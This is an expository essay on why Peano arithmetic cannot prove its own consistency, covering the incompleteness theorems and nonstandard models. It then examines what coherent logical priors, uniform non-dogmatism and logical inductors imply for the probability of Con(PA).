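# Con(PA), the Consistency of Peano Arithmetic, as a Test for Logical Probability

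## What Con(PA) says and why Peano arithmetic cannot prove it

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard first-order axiom system for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language contains a sentence, Con(PA), which states that no contradiction follows from the axioms of PA. A theorem Kurt Gödel announced in 1931 implies that PA cannot prove Con(PA) if PA is consistent. Almost all mathematicians nevertheless believe that Con(PA) is true.

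This makes Con(PA) a natural test for theories of logical probability, which assign degrees of belief to mathematical sentences much as ordinary probability theory assigns them to the weather or the roll of a die. A long enough calculation can resolve uncertainty about a large multiplication, but no derivation from the axioms of PA can prove Con(PA). A method that starts from those axioms therefore has to assign the sentence a probability without proving it.

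### Peano arithmetic and the form of its sentences

The language of PA has symbols for zero, addition, multiplication, equality and "less than or equal to", and a symbol S for the successor of a number, which is the next number after it. Each number n has a name, its numeral, which consists of n copies of S followed by 0. The axioms fall into two groups. The first is a finite list called Robinson arithmetic, or Q. In the version in Freund's *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023), the axioms of Q are that different numbers have different successors, that 0 is the only number that is not a successor, that x ≤ y holds when some z added to x gives y, and four equations for addition and multiplication: x + 0 = x, x + Sy = S(x + y), x × 0 = 0 and x × Sy = (x × y) + x. Q is too weak to prove even that x + y = y + x.

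The other group consists of the induction axioms, one for each formula φ(x) of the language. The axiom for φ is that if φ holds of 0, and holds of Sx whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. Since there are infinitely many formulas, PA has infinitely many axioms, but a program can easily tell whether a given sentence is one of them.

Arithmetic sentences can be classified by how they use "for every" and "there is". If all of a sentence's quantifiers have explicit bounds ("for every x up to 1,000"), a finite calculation decides it. An existential (Σ1) sentence states that some number passes such a check. A search will eventually confirm it if it is true but will run forever if it is false. A universal (Π1) sentence states that every number passes the check, so a search can refute it but never confirm it. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two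 primes, has this form. A Π2 sentence states that for every number there is another such that a check succeeds. The twin prime conjecture, for example, states that for every n there is a pair of primes above n that differ by 2. No finite search can confirm it, and none can refute it, because a pair may still lie beyond the numbers searched.

Q is weak, but it proves every true existential sentence. Freund shows that if a number n passes the check, Q can carry out the calculation for n and conclude that some number passes. It follows that a theory containing Q is consistent exactly when every universal sentence it proves is true. If such a theory proved a false universal sentence, the negation of that sentence would be a true existential sentence, so Q would prove it and the theory would contain a contradiction.

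### Proofs as numbers

The language of PA refers only to numbers, so Gödel encoded proofs as numbers. A formula is a finite string of symbols, and a proof is a finite sequence of formulas in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. To encode a formula, we assign a number to each symbol and combine the resulting sequence into a single number, for instance by using the entries as exponents of successive primes. The same method then combines the codes of a proof's formulas into a code for the proof. The details of the scheme do not matter as long as a machine can convert expressions to codes and back.

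To find out whether the number p codes a PA-proof of the formula with code x, one decodes p and checks it line by line. This is a calculation, and a formula of arithmetic, Prf(p, x), expresses its outcome. For any two particular numbers PA proves either Prf(p, x) or its negation, whichever is correct. The formula Prov(x), short for "there is a p such that Prf(p, x)", then expresses provability in PA. With ⌜A⌝ for the numeral of the code of A, Con(PA) is the sentence

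¬Prov(⌜0=1⌝), or equivalently: for every p, ¬Prf(p, ⌜0=1⌝).

Con(PA) is a universal sentence, like Goldbach's conjecture. It has one instance for each number: 0 does not code a proof of 0=1, 1 does not code a proof of 0=1, and so on. Anyone can check any instance mechanically, and if PA is consistent, it proves every one of them. But by the second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot then prove the single sentence that covers them all.

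### The second incompleteness theorem

Write □A for Prov(⌜A⌝), ⊥ for 0=1, and ⊢ A for "the theory T proves A". The theorem assumes that T contains Q and that its provability formula meets three conditions:

- (P1) If ⊢ A, then ⊢ □A.
- (P2) ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- (P3) ⊢ □A → □□A.

Under these assumptions, if T is consistent, then T does not prove ¬□⊥.

PA meets all three conditions. P1 holds because "there is a proof of A" is an existential sentence, and PA proves the true ones. P2 holds because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A and adding B as the last line gives a proof of B, and PA can describe this operation and verify that it works. P3 takes the most work, because PA must carry out the argument for P1 internally. The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* put the length of this step at about a dozen pages. Gödel only outlined a proof. According to the Stanford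 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, the first detailed one appeared in a 1939 textbook by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays, and Martin Löb put the conditions into their present form in 1955.

One more tool is necessary, the diagonal lemma. For any formula φ(x) it supplies a sentence D such that T proves D ↔ φ(⌜D⌝). The trick is a substitution that a machine can perform: take a formula with one free variable and insert the formula's own code in place of the variable. Let δ(x) be the formula "the result of performing this substitution on x has property φ", and perform the substitution on δ itself. The sentence that comes out is equivalent to the claim that its own code has property φ. With "is not provable" as φ, the lemma yields a sentence G, the Gödel sentence, for which ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. The rest is short:

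1. ⊢ G → (□G → ⊥), by the choice of G.
2. ⊢ □(G → (□G → ⊥)), from line 1 by P1.
3. ⊢ □G → (□□G → □⊥), from line 2 by two uses of P2.
4. ⊢ □G → □⊥, from line 3, because P3 supplies □G → □□G.
5. ⊢ ¬□⊥ → ¬□G, from line 4.

Suppose T proves its own consistency, ¬□⊥. By line 5, T proves ¬□G, and hence G. By P1, T also proves □G, so T is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove ¬□⊥.

When T is PA, line 5 amounts to Con(PA) → G. PA also proves the converse, because ⊥ implies every sentence, so a proof of ⊥ would yield a proof of G. PA therefore proves that G, the self-referential sentence of the first incompleteness theorem, is equivalent to Con(PA).

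Freund instead uses Löb's theorem, which states that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. Con(PA) is the instance of □A → A in which A is 0=1, so PA cannot prove it if PA is consistent. More generally, PA proves "if PA proves A, then A" only for those sentences A that it proves anyway, even though the principle looks harmless to anyone who trusts PA.

The theorem concerns only what can be derived from PA's axioms, and it gives no reason to doubt that PA is consistent. A proof of Con(PA) inside PA would have been poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. The theorem also does not rule out proofs by other means. Standard set theory proves Con(PA), and Gerhard Gentzen proved it in 1936 using an induction principle that goes beyond PA. Sergei Artemov has argued that PA can establish its own consistency if consistency is stated as a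 series of claims instead of a single sentence.

### What it would take to refute Con(PA)

The proof that PA cannot prove Con(PA) assumes only that PA is consistent. The proof that PA cannot refute Con(PA) either needs the stronger assumption that PA proves no false existential sentence (1-consistency). The negation of Con(PA) is the existential sentence "some number codes a proof of 0=1". If PA proved this sentence and were 1-consistent, such a number would exist, and the proof it codes would make PA inconsistent. Consistency alone is not enough for this argument, because a consistent theory can prove that a number with some property exists even when no natural number has it.

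A simple example of a theory that does this is PA+¬Con(PA), which is PA with the negation of Con(PA) as an extra axiom. If PA is consistent, so is this theory, because otherwise PA would prove Con(PA), which the second theorem rules out. Yet the theory proves its own inconsistency, because its extra axiom is that some number codes a derivation of 0=1 from PA, and any derivation from PA is also a derivation from a larger theory. Its only false axiom is this existential one, and by the result about universal sentences above, every universal sentence it proves is true.

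By Gödel's completeness theorem, a separate result from 1929, every consistent first-order theory has a model, a structure in which all its axioms are true. So if PA is consistent, PA+¬Con(PA) has a model M. M contains the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, ... and, because ¬Con(PA) is true in M, an element c that satisfies Prf(c, ⌜0=1⌝). This c cannot be an ordinary number, because PA proves for each ordinary n that n does not code a proof of 0=1, and everything PA proves is true in M. For each ordinary n, Q also proves that anything less than or equal to n is one of 0, 1, ..., n, and that everything is comparable with n, so c is greater than every ordinary number. Models of PA with such extra elements are called nonstandard, and the same argument shows that every model of PA+¬Con(PA) is nonstandard.

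Seen from outside M, c does not code a proof. A real proof has finitely many lines, each of finite length, so its code is an ordinary number. In c, either the number of "lines" or the length of some "line" is a nonstandard element of M. PA proves the consistency of each finite set of its own axioms, a property called reflexivity that Andrzej Mostowski established in 1952, so all of these consistency statements are true in M. The "proof" c must therefore use "axioms" that come after all the real ones in the list, such as induction for a formula of nonstandard length.

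Constructing a model like M does not require set theory. In *Arithmetization of metamathematics in a general setting*, Feferman (1960) proved that PA can interpret PA+¬Con(PA). This means that one can redefine "number", "plus" and "times" inside PA so that every theorem of PA+¬Con(PA) becomes a theorem of PA. *My route to arithmetization*, Feferman's memoir of that work, gives a shorter argument that he learnt from Per Lindström, which shows in PA that a model of PA+¬Con(PA) can be defined whether or not Con(PA) holds. If Con(PA) holds, then the second incompleteness theorem, which PA can prove, implies that PA+¬Con(PA) is consistent, and an arithmetical version of the completeness theorem defines a model of it. If Con(PA) fails, the numbers as they stand are already a model.

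### Consistency sentences that PA does prove

The theorem concerns one sentence, and other sentences might seem to express the consistency of PA equally well. Some of these PA does prove.

The simplest uses a variant notion of proof that J. Barkley Rosser introduced in 1936 to strengthen the first incompleteness theorem. A number p is a Rosser proof of A when p codes an ordinary proof of A and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬A. If PA is consistent, the second condition excludes nothing, so the same sentences have Rosser proofs as have ordinary proofs. PA can prove its "consistency" in Rosser's sense, the sentence "there is no Rosser proof of 0=1", by a finite check. PA proves 0≠1, so some number k codes a proof of it. A Rosser proof of 0=1 cannot be larger than k, since k would then be a smaller proof of the negation. PA can verify one at a time that none of the numbers from 0 to k codes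 a proof of 0=1.

Feferman kept the notion of proof and changed the description of the axioms. Arrange the axioms of PA in a list, and let π*(x) state that x is an axiom of PA and that the axioms up to and including x are jointly consistent. Then π* picks out the longest consistent initial stretch of the list. If PA is consistent, this stretch is the whole list, so π* holds of the axioms of PA and nothing else. By reflexivity, PA also proves of each actual axiom that it satisfies π*. Yet PA proves that no contradiction follows from the axioms satisfying π*. A contradiction would use only finitely many of them, one of these would come last in the list, and π* holds of that one only if the axioms up to and including it are jointly consistent. In the nonstandard model M, which satisfies the statement that PA is inconsistent, π* cuts off the list at some nonstandard point before the axioms become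 jointly inconsistent.

Neither construction contradicts the theorem, because in each case the provability formula does not meet the theorem's conditions. For Rosser's formula, Freund says P3 is the condition one should expect to fail. For π*, P1 and P2 hold, so P3 must fail. It fails because π* contains a claim of consistency, which is universal, so "provable from the axioms satisfying π*" is not an existential statement that PA can prove whenever it is true. Feferman also proved a general version of the second theorem that excludes such cases by requiring the formula that lists the axioms to be existential. If such a formula lists the axioms of a consistent extension of PA, the extension does not prove the consistency sentence built from that formula. Feferman later noticed that the formula's form does not matter when a finite part of PA, such as Q, is enough to verify which sentences are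 axioms, at least if PA is 1-consistent.

Auerbach, in *How to Say Things with Formalisms*, argues that a faithful rendering of provability ought to meet the conditions. This defends them against the kind of suspicion one might still have, that logicians chose them to save the theorem. Freund argues that the conditions are what make a consistency sentence useful, a reason that seems to me free of any such circularity.

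Hilbert wanted consistency proofs because the consistency of a theory guarantees the truth of the universal sentences it proves. Let ψ be universal and suppose PA proves it. If ψ were false, its negation would be a true existential sentence, PA would prove that too, and PA would be inconsistent. With P1 to P3 and an internal version of the result about existential sentences, we can carry out this reasoning within PA, so Con(PA) implies "if PA proves ψ, then ψ" for every universal ψ. The argument does not work for Rosser's substitute.

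The three conditions are still not enough to single out provability. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* includes an exercise to show that the formula "x codes a sentence" also satisfies them, although it has nothing to do with proof. The standard Con(PA) is fixed by how it is built, from the ordinary rules of proof and a formula that lists the axioms just as the definition of PA does. This sentence is the one that matters for logical probability, because any method that gives probability 1 to the theorems of PA automatically gives probability 1 to the Rosser and Feferman sentences, and doing so provides no information about consistency.

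### Probabilities over sentences

An assignment of probabilities is a function P that takes each sentence of the language to a number between 0 and 1. When someone fixes it before the relevant proofs are known, it is a logical prior. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, calls an assignment coherent if it obeys three rules:

- P(⊤) = 1, where ⊤ is a logical truth.
- Logically equivalent sentences have the same probability.
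- P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ) for all sentences φ and ψ.

Substituting ⊤ for φ in the last rule gives P(ψ) + P(¬ψ) = 1. The rules also imply that if φ entails ψ, then ψ is at least as probable as φ. An assignment over PA also gives probability 1 to each of PA's axioms. It must then give probability 1 to every theorem, because a proof uses only finitely many axioms, and their conjunction has probability 1 and entails the theorem.

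Coherent assignments have an equivalent description that is often easier to work with. A complete theory is a consistent set of sentences that contains, for every sentence of the language, either the sentence or its negation. If we spread a total weight of 1 over the complete theories that contain PA, and let P(φ) be the weight of those that contain φ, then P is coherent, and every coherent assignment over PA arises in this way. There are uncountably many complete theories, so "weight" means a probability measure, and a single theory may have weight zero. Yuan states the theorem, which he believes is due to Haim Gaifman, with P(φ) as the probability that φ is true in a randomly chosen model of PA. The two versions agree because the sentences true in a model form a complete theory.

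The usual defence of coherence is that an incoherent bettor will accept some set of bets that is certain to lose money. But coherence requires logical omniscience, meaning that the assignment already gives probability 1 to every consequence of its axioms, however long the shortest proof. Yuan illustrates this with the 10^100th digit of π. A sensible person gives each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 1/10, since nobody has the computing power to find the answer. But the digit is the outcome of a finite calculation, and PA proves the sentence that states it correctly. The digit therefore has its actual value in every complete theory that contains PA, including the theories of nonstandard models. A coherent assignment over PA must give one of the ten sentences probability 1 and the other nine probability 0, so the person's 1/10 is incoherent.

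If PA is consistent, some complete theories that contain PA also contain Con(PA), and others contain ¬Con(PA). An assignment can therefore be certain of every theorem of PA and still be uncertain about Con(PA). Yuan uses this sentence to show what a coherent assignment can learn. Conditioning on the consistency of PA removes the models in which PA is "inconsistent", whereas computing digits of π would not change such an assignment at all. Every instance of Con(PA), "n does not code a proof of 0=1", has probability 1, but coherence does not require the universal sentence to have probability 1. That takes a further rule, such as the Gaifman condition, which makes the probability of a universal sentence the limit of the probabilities of finite conjunctions of its instances. Without such a rule, a coherent assignment may give ¬Con(PA) positive probability, and if PA is consistent, all of that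 probability goes to complete theories that are false of the ordinary numbers.

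## What Gödel's theorem implies for P(Con(PA)) and P(PA+Con(PA)|PA)

A coherent assignment over PA can give Con(PA) any probability from 0 to 1. To see this, assume, here and in what follows, that the theorems of PA are true of the ordinary numbers, so that PA is both consistent and 1-consistent. Take a complete theory T⁺ that contains PA and Con(PA), and another, T⁻, that contains PA and ¬Con(PA). Let V⁺ be the function that gives 1 to the sentences in T⁺ and 0 to all others, and let V⁻ do the same for T⁻. For any number q from 0 to 1, the mixture

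P(φ) = q·V⁺(φ) + (1 − q)·V⁻(φ)

is coherent over PA, because it spreads a total weight of 1 over two complete theories that contain PA. It gives Con(PA) the probability q.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, describe how to build such complete theories. To get T⁺, start with PA+Con(PA), go through all sentences in a fixed order, and add each one unless its negation already follows from the theory built so far. A program cannot do this exactly, since its search for a proof of the negation may run forever. But it can add the sentence provisionally and, if it later finds such a proof, remove the sentence and revise any later choices that depended on it. The choice about any given sentence changes only finitely often, so T⁺ and T⁻ are limit-computable, and so is the mixture if q is rational. Mercier and colleagues need mixtures because conditioning never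 changes an assignment whose only values are 0 and 1. Their complete theories differ over extra empirical predicates, but the method also works for Con(PA).

The designer of such a prior chooses the probability of Con(PA). Any reason to prefer 0.99 to 0.01 has to come from something other than coherence.

### Sentences whose probabilities are linked to Con(PA)

Coherence does link Con(PA) to other sentences, because sentences that PA proves equivalent must have the same probability. PA proves that Con(PA) is equivalent to the Gödel sentence G and to Con(PA+¬Con(PA)), the statement that PA remains consistent when its own inconsistency is added as an axiom.

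In general PA+A is inconsistent exactly when PA proves ¬A, and PA can verify this. So Con(PA+¬Con(PA)) amounts to "PA does not prove Con(PA)", or ¬□¬□⊥ in the notation of the incompleteness proof. If PA is inconsistent it proves everything, including Con(PA), which gives ⊢ □⊥ → □¬□⊥. The converse takes four lines:

1. ⊢ ¬□⊥ → G, because PA proves that Con(PA) implies G.
2. ⊢ □¬□⊥ → □G, from line 1 by P1 and P2.
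3. ⊢ □G → □⊥, which was line 4 in the proof of the second theorem.
4. ⊢ □¬□⊥ → □⊥, from lines 2 and 3.

Line 4 is the second incompleteness theorem itself, proved inside PA. It follows that

P(Con(PA)) = P(G) = P(Con(PA+¬Con(PA))).

Anyone who conditions on ¬Con(PA) therefore becomes certain that the axioms they have just adopted are inconsistent, even though their probabilities are coherent.

Coherence requires only that Con(PA+Con(PA)) be no more probable than Con(PA). Con(PA+Con(PA)) amounts to ¬□□⊥, "PA does not refute Con(PA)". By P3, PA proves □⊥ → □□⊥, so Con(PA+Con(PA)) implies Con(PA). PA does not prove the converse. If it did, PA+Con(PA) would prove its own consistency. *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq* states the second theorem for every computably axiomatized extension of PA, so PA+Con(PA) would then be inconsistent and PA would refute Con(PA). A coherent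 assignment may therefore give Con(PA) probability 0.9 and Con(PA+Con(PA)) only 0.3. The difference of 0.6 goes to complete theories in which PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency.

These derivations use only the three provability conditions, so they also apply to other consistency sentences. *Provability Logic* (2021) interprets □A as "A is true in every model of PA of a certain low complexity" and shows that P1 and P3 hold under this interpretation. P2 is immediate, because anything that follows from sentences true in a model is also true in that model. The sentence "PA has a model of this kind" therefore satisfies the same relations, with its own Gödel sentence.

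Proofs of Con(PA) from outside PA also give inequalities between probabilities. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) points out that Gödel's theorem does not require such proofs to use a system stronger than PA. Gentzen's proof, for instance, uses a weak base theory plus a principle that PA cannot prove, and the resulting system is neither weaker nor stronger than PA. If a single sentence A expresses the extra principle, then PA proves A → Con(PA), so P(Con(PA)) ≥ P(A). The proof does not give a value for P(A).

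### Nonstandard models and real contradictions

A coherent assignment over PA gives probability 1 to each bounded consistency statement Con(PA)(n), the statement that PA has no proof of a contradiction of at most n symbols. There are only finitely many strings of that length (once variables are spelled out in a finite alphabet), so PA can check them all and prove Con(PA)(n). A probability of 0.1 for ¬Con(PA) therefore cannot mean a 10% chance that someone will one day derive 0=1 from the axioms of PA.

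For any coherent assignment, over PA or over a weaker theory, we can split the doubt about Con(PA) into two parts:

P(¬Con(PA)) = lim P(¬Con(PA)(n)) + r,

where the limit is taken as n grows. The limit is the credence that a real contradiction exists, one with an ordinary number of symbols. The remainder r is the weight on complete theories in which PA has a "proof" of 0=1 longer than any ordinary number. Over PA the limit is 0, and all the doubt is in r. Yuan describes coherent uncertainty given PA as uncertainty about which model is the "true" natural numbers, and r is uncertainty of that kind.

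A logician who gives 1% to the discovery of a contradiction within the next thousand years has the opposite sort of doubt. She gives positive probability to ¬Con(PA)(n) for some particular n, and she may well set r to 0, because by "number" she means an ordinary number. Since PA is in fact consistent, her 1% is incoherent over PA, for the same reason as a probability of 1/10 for a distant digit of π. If PA were inconsistent, no assignment over PA would be coherent, since 0=1 would be a theorem and would need probability 1. So a coherent assignment over PA cannot represent the fear that PA might really be inconsistent.

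Bets illustrate the difference. *Results from MIRI's December Workshop* (Fallenstein, 2013) reports on a Machine Intelligence Research Institute meeting about probabilities for mathematical statements. One reader asked what a probability for the twin prime conjecture could mean, and a reply below the post described a choice. Suppose we live in a simulation, and its operator offers either to toss a coin that lets the simulation run forever with probability p, or to run it one more step each time a search finds a new pair of twin primes. Someone indifferent between the two offers gives the conjecture a probability of roughly p.

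For Con(PA), the corresponding offer is to run the simulation until a search finds a contradiction in PA. Someone with coherent probabilities over PA who gives Con(PA) 0.9 is still certain, for every ordinary n, that the simulation will be running after n steps of the search. With a p = 0.9 coin, there is a 10% chance that the simulation ends immediately, so they should prefer the search, unless they care about "steps" that come after all the ordinary ones. The bet measures the limit in the formula above, and r has no effect on it.

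### The argument that the conditional must be 1

There is a short argument that P(Con(PA)|PA) should be 1. Suppose the axioms of PA are true. The rules of proof preserve truth, so every theorem of PA is true. Since 0=1 is false, it is not a theorem, and PA is consistent. The truth of PA therefore implies Con(PA).

This argument is sound for the ordinary numbers, but it relies on the claim that all theorems are true. No sentence of arithmetic expresses that claim, so a prior over such sentences cannot assign it a probability. Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth shows that no formula of arithmetic holds of exactly the codes of the true sentences. *From Tarski to Gödel* (2018) gives a version suited to this problem: for any formula A(x), PA becomes inconsistent if we add A(⌜B⌝) ↔ B for every sentence B. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L such that PA proves L ↔ ¬A(⌜L⌝),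 so adding A(⌜L⌝) ↔ L gives a contradiction.

Conditioning on PA means conditioning on each of its axioms, which is weaker than conditioning on "everything PA proves is true". The nonstandard model M of PA+¬Con(PA) satisfies every axiom of PA, so conditioning on PA does not rule out the theory of M. The step from the axioms to all theorems fails in M because M's "proof" of 0=1 uses nonstandard "axioms", and the truth of the real axioms implies nothing about these.

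PA can carry out the argument in pieces. For any fixed limit on the complexity of sentences, it has a formula that defines truth for sentences within that limit, a standard fact that Mercier and colleagues also mention. With these formulas, PA can prove the consistency of each finite set of its axioms, after rewriting proofs so that every line stays within the limit. Each of those consistency statements has probability 1, but a coherent assignment can still give Con(PA) a probability below 1.

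*From Tarski to Gödel* shows that the missing step is closely related to the incompleteness theorem. If PA proved its own consistency, we could construct a formula that behaves consistently as a truth predicate for all of arithmetic. Tarski's theorem rules this out, so PA does not prove its own consistency.

One can extend the language of PA with a symbol for truth, add axioms that determine the truth of a compound sentence from the truth of its parts, and allow the new symbol in the induction axioms. The resulting theory proves that every theorem of PA is true, and hence Con(PA), so Con(PA) has probability 1 given that theory. But the theory is stronger than PA and cannot prove its own consistency, so the same problem arises for its consistency sentence. Some philosophers hold that anyone who accepts PA is committed to Con(PA), but that is a claim about what accepting a theory involves,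 and it does not follow from coherence.

### Conditioning on infinitely many axioms

So far PA has been part of the background, with probability 1. For P(PA+Con(PA)|PA), the prior is instead coherent over pure logic, and PA is one theory among many. No single sentence says that all the axioms of PA hold, so this conditional probability needs a definition.

List the axioms of PA, and let Cₙ be the conjunction of the first n. Each Cₙ₊₁ implies Cₙ, so the probabilities P(Cₙ) never increase and must have a limit. Define

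P(PA) = lim P(Cₙ) and P(PA+Con(PA)) = lim P(Cₙ ∧ Con(PA)).

If P(PA) is above 0, the conditional probability is their ratio,

P(PA+Con(PA)|PA) = P(PA+Con(PA)) / P(PA) = lim P(Con(PA)|Cₙ).

The order of the list doesn't matter, because every finite set of axioms from one list appears in a long enough initial part of any other. In *Logical Prior Probability*, Demski (2012) uses an equivalent definition for his own prior, where the probability of a set of sentences is the probability that a randomly generated theory contains all of them.

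PA has no finite axiomatization. If it had one, we could replace the limit with a single sentence, and any prior that gives every consistent sentence positive probability would give PA positive probability too. To see why it has none, suppose a finite set F of its axioms implied all the others. PA proves Con(F) by reflexivity, so F would prove it too, and F would be inconsistent by the second incompleteness theorem. Mostowski's reflexivity theorem also covers every extension of PA in the same language, so the argument also shows that no consistent sentence of arithmetic implies all of PA.

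A prior can therefore give every consistent sentence positive probability and still give PA probability 0. Let σ₁, σ₂, ... be a list of all the consistent sentences. Since σₖ does not imply PA, some complete theory contains σₖ and the negation of some axiom of PA. A prior that gives each such theory weight 1/2ᵏ is coherent and gives every σₖ positive probability, but it puts no weight on theories that contain PA, so P(PA) = 0. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the danger with the axioms of set theory. If each of infinitely many axioms had probability 1/2 independently of the rest, the first n would all hold with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the whole theory would have probability 0.

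When P(PA) is 0, the ratio is 0/0, and P(Con(PA)|Cₙ) may have no limit to use instead. We can choose longer and longer conjunctions D₁, D₂, ... of PA's axioms, far enough apart that Dₖ does not imply Dₖ₊₁ even together with Con(PA) or ¬Con(PA). This is possible because no consistent sentence implies all of PA. For each k, we put weight 9/10ᵏ on a complete theory that contains Dₖ and ¬Dₖ₊₁, together with Con(PA) if k is odd and ¬Con(PA) if k is even. Then P(Dₖ) is 1/10ᵏ⁻¹, which tends to 0. But P(Con(PA)|Dₖ) is 10/11 for odd k and 1/11 for even k, so a reasoner with this prior who adopted PA's axioms in stages would alternate forever between confidence in Con(PA) and disbelief.

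### Bounds on the conditional probability

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore list a stronger requirement, uniform non-dogmatism, which says that every consistent computably enumerable theory should get positive probability. They trace its formal version to Demski. They also describe logical inductors, computable processes that revise their probabilities every day in such a way that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited gains at limited risk by betting against them. Logical inductors meet the requirement in the limit. If a coherent prior meets it, P(PA+Con(PA)|PA) lies strictly between 0 and 1.

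The proof is short. Each Cₙ holds either together with Con(PA) or together with ¬Con(PA), so P(Cₙ) = P(Cₙ ∧ Con(PA)) + P(Cₙ ∧ ¬Con(PA)). Taking limits gives

P(PA) = P(PA+Con(PA)) + P(PA+¬Con(PA)).

Both theories on the right are consistent, and a program can list the axioms of either one, since each adds a single sentence to PA. Both therefore have positive probability by the requirement. Hence 0 < P(PA+Con(PA)) < P(PA).

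The bounds cannot be narrowed, because reweighting any prior that meets the requirement can give P(PA+Con(PA)|PA) any value strictly between 0 and 1. The reweighting multiplies the weight on the complete theories that contain PA+Con(PA) by one positive factor and the weight on those that contain PA+¬Con(PA) by another, with the factors chosen to keep the total weight of PA the same. Every theory that had positive probability still has it, so the new prior also meets the requirement.

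A preference for simple theories does not seem to determine P(PA+Con(PA)|PA) either. A program that lists the axioms of PA+¬Con(PA) differs from one for PA+Con(PA) by a single negation sign, so a prior that weights theories by the length of such programs will give them similar weights and will not push the conditional probability close to 1.

The requirement also gives some probability to PA+¬Con(PA), which is false of the ordinary numbers. The Gaifman condition rules this out, because every instance of Con(PA) is certain given PA, and the condition then makes Con(PA) certain given PA too. So no coherent prior can both satisfy the Gaifman condition and give every consistent computably enumerable theory positive probability.

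### Repeating the step from PA to PA+Con(PA)

The same requirement implies more when we add consistency statements repeatedly. Let PA₀ be PA, and let PAₙ₊₁ be PAₙ plus Con(PAₙ). Each added statement is true, so all these theories are consistent, and by the second theorem none of them proves its own consistency. Let pₙ be P(Con(PAₙ)|PAₙ), the confidence that PAₙ is consistent, given its axioms. Then p₀ is P(PA+Con(PA)|PA).

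By definition pₙ = P(PAₙ₊₁)/P(PAₙ). When we multiply the first n of these ratios, everything cancels except the two ends:

p₀ · p₁ · ... · pₙ₋₁ = P(PAₙ) / P(PA).

The union of all the PAₙ, written PA_ω, is consistent because its axioms are all true, and a program can list them. The requirement therefore gives PA_ω positive probability. P(PAₙ) falls towards P(PA_ω) as n grows, so the infinite product of the pₙ equals P(PA_ω)/P(PA), which is above 0. An infinite product of numbers between 0 and 1 can be positive only if the sum of their differences from 1 is finite. The doubts 1 − pₙ therefore have a finite sum, so pₙ tends to 1.

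So if a prior meets the requirement, pₙ cannot stay fixed at a value below 1. If pₙ is always 0.9, for example, the probability given PA that the first 50 consistency statements are all true is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, and it tends to 0 as the number of steps grows.

Even if the pₙ tend to 1, their product still tends to 0 if they approach 1 too slowly. For example, Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the probability that a run of successes will continue, gives pₙ = (n+1)/(n+2) = 1 − 1/(n+2) after n successes in n trials. The product of the first n factors is then 1/(n+1), which tends to 0. If instead pₙ = 1 − 1/(n+2)², the product is (n+2)/(2(n+1)), which tends to 1/2.

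| Rule for pₙ | p₀ | Product of 10 factors | Product of 50 factors | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 at every step | 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1 − 1/(n+2) | 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 1 − 1/(n+2)² | 0.75 | 0.545 | 0.510 | 0.5 |
| 1 − 1/(n+2)², except that p₀ = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0073 | 0.0068 | 0.0067 |

As the last row shows, this implies little about Con(PA) itself. Changing one factor to another positive number cannot turn a positive product into zero. The reweighting described above also changes p₀ without affecting any later pₙ, because those are all conditional on Con(PA). A prior can therefore meet the requirement, have pₙ close to 1 for large n, and still give Con(PA) a probability of 0.01 given PA.

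The sequence does not end in certainty either. PA_ω cannot prove its own consistency sentence, and P(Con(PA_ω)|PA_ω) can again have any value strictly between 0 and 1. Another infinite sequence begins from PA_ω, and the same argument applies to it.

### Why use Con(PA) as a benchmark

A theory of logical probability could be tested on many sentences other than Con(PA), such as those stating remote digits of π. These sentences are a good test of how a reasoner copes with a calculation it cannot finish. But PA settles every digit of π, so these sentences cannot test how a method treats sentences that PA leaves open.

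Nobody knows whether PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, refutes it or leaves it open. If PA proves or refutes it, a coherent assignment over PA must give it 1 or 0, respectively. If PA leaves it open, any value is permitted. Until someone finds out which, we cannot tell whether giving the conjecture 0.9 is a mistake. The standard axioms of set theory are known to leave open the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, but mathematicians do not agree on whether it is true, so there is no accepted answer to compare a prior with.

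Con(PA) is known to be a sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute, it has an accepted answer, and its instances can serve as evidence. We can therefore ask whether a method reaches the accepted answer and whether the evidence contributes to that result.

### Shalizi's objection

Some critics reject Bayesian probabilities for mathematical statements. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2021), in *Bayesianism in Math*, starts from the standard definition of probability, which assigns weights to sets of possible worlds. For mathematical statements, the worlds would have to be something like models of a set of axioms. A conjecture that the axioms prove or refute then has probability 1 or 0 from the start, which leaves nothing to learn. If the axioms leave it open, it can have a probability in between, but no theorem will change it, because theorems have probability 1 and conditioning on something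 with probability 1 has no effect.

For coherent assignments over PA, all of this is correct. A mathematician could prove Con(PA)(n) for larger and larger n, and P(Con(PA)) would never change. But Shalizi also mentions, and sets aside as boring, the possibility that the worlds obey different axioms, which is the setting of P(PA+Con(PA)|PA). In a prior over pure logic, the axioms of PA do not start with probability 1, so conditioning on them can change the probability of Con(PA), as the prior that swings between 10/11 and 1/11 shows. The objection does not apply to this kind of learning, although it is learning from new axioms and not from proofs.

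A reasoner can learn from proofs only if it is unsure of theorems it has not yet proved. In a comment on Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield gives an example. You have worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and you are 50% sure of it. A friend tells you that for height 0 it gives the correct area of a ring. A correct formula would certainly pass this test, and you had put the probability that the formula is wrong but still passes at 0.1. You had therefore given it a 0.6 probability of passing, and your confidence rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. Simple algebra settles whether the formula passes, so a coherent reasoner would have known the result in advance and learnt nothing from it.

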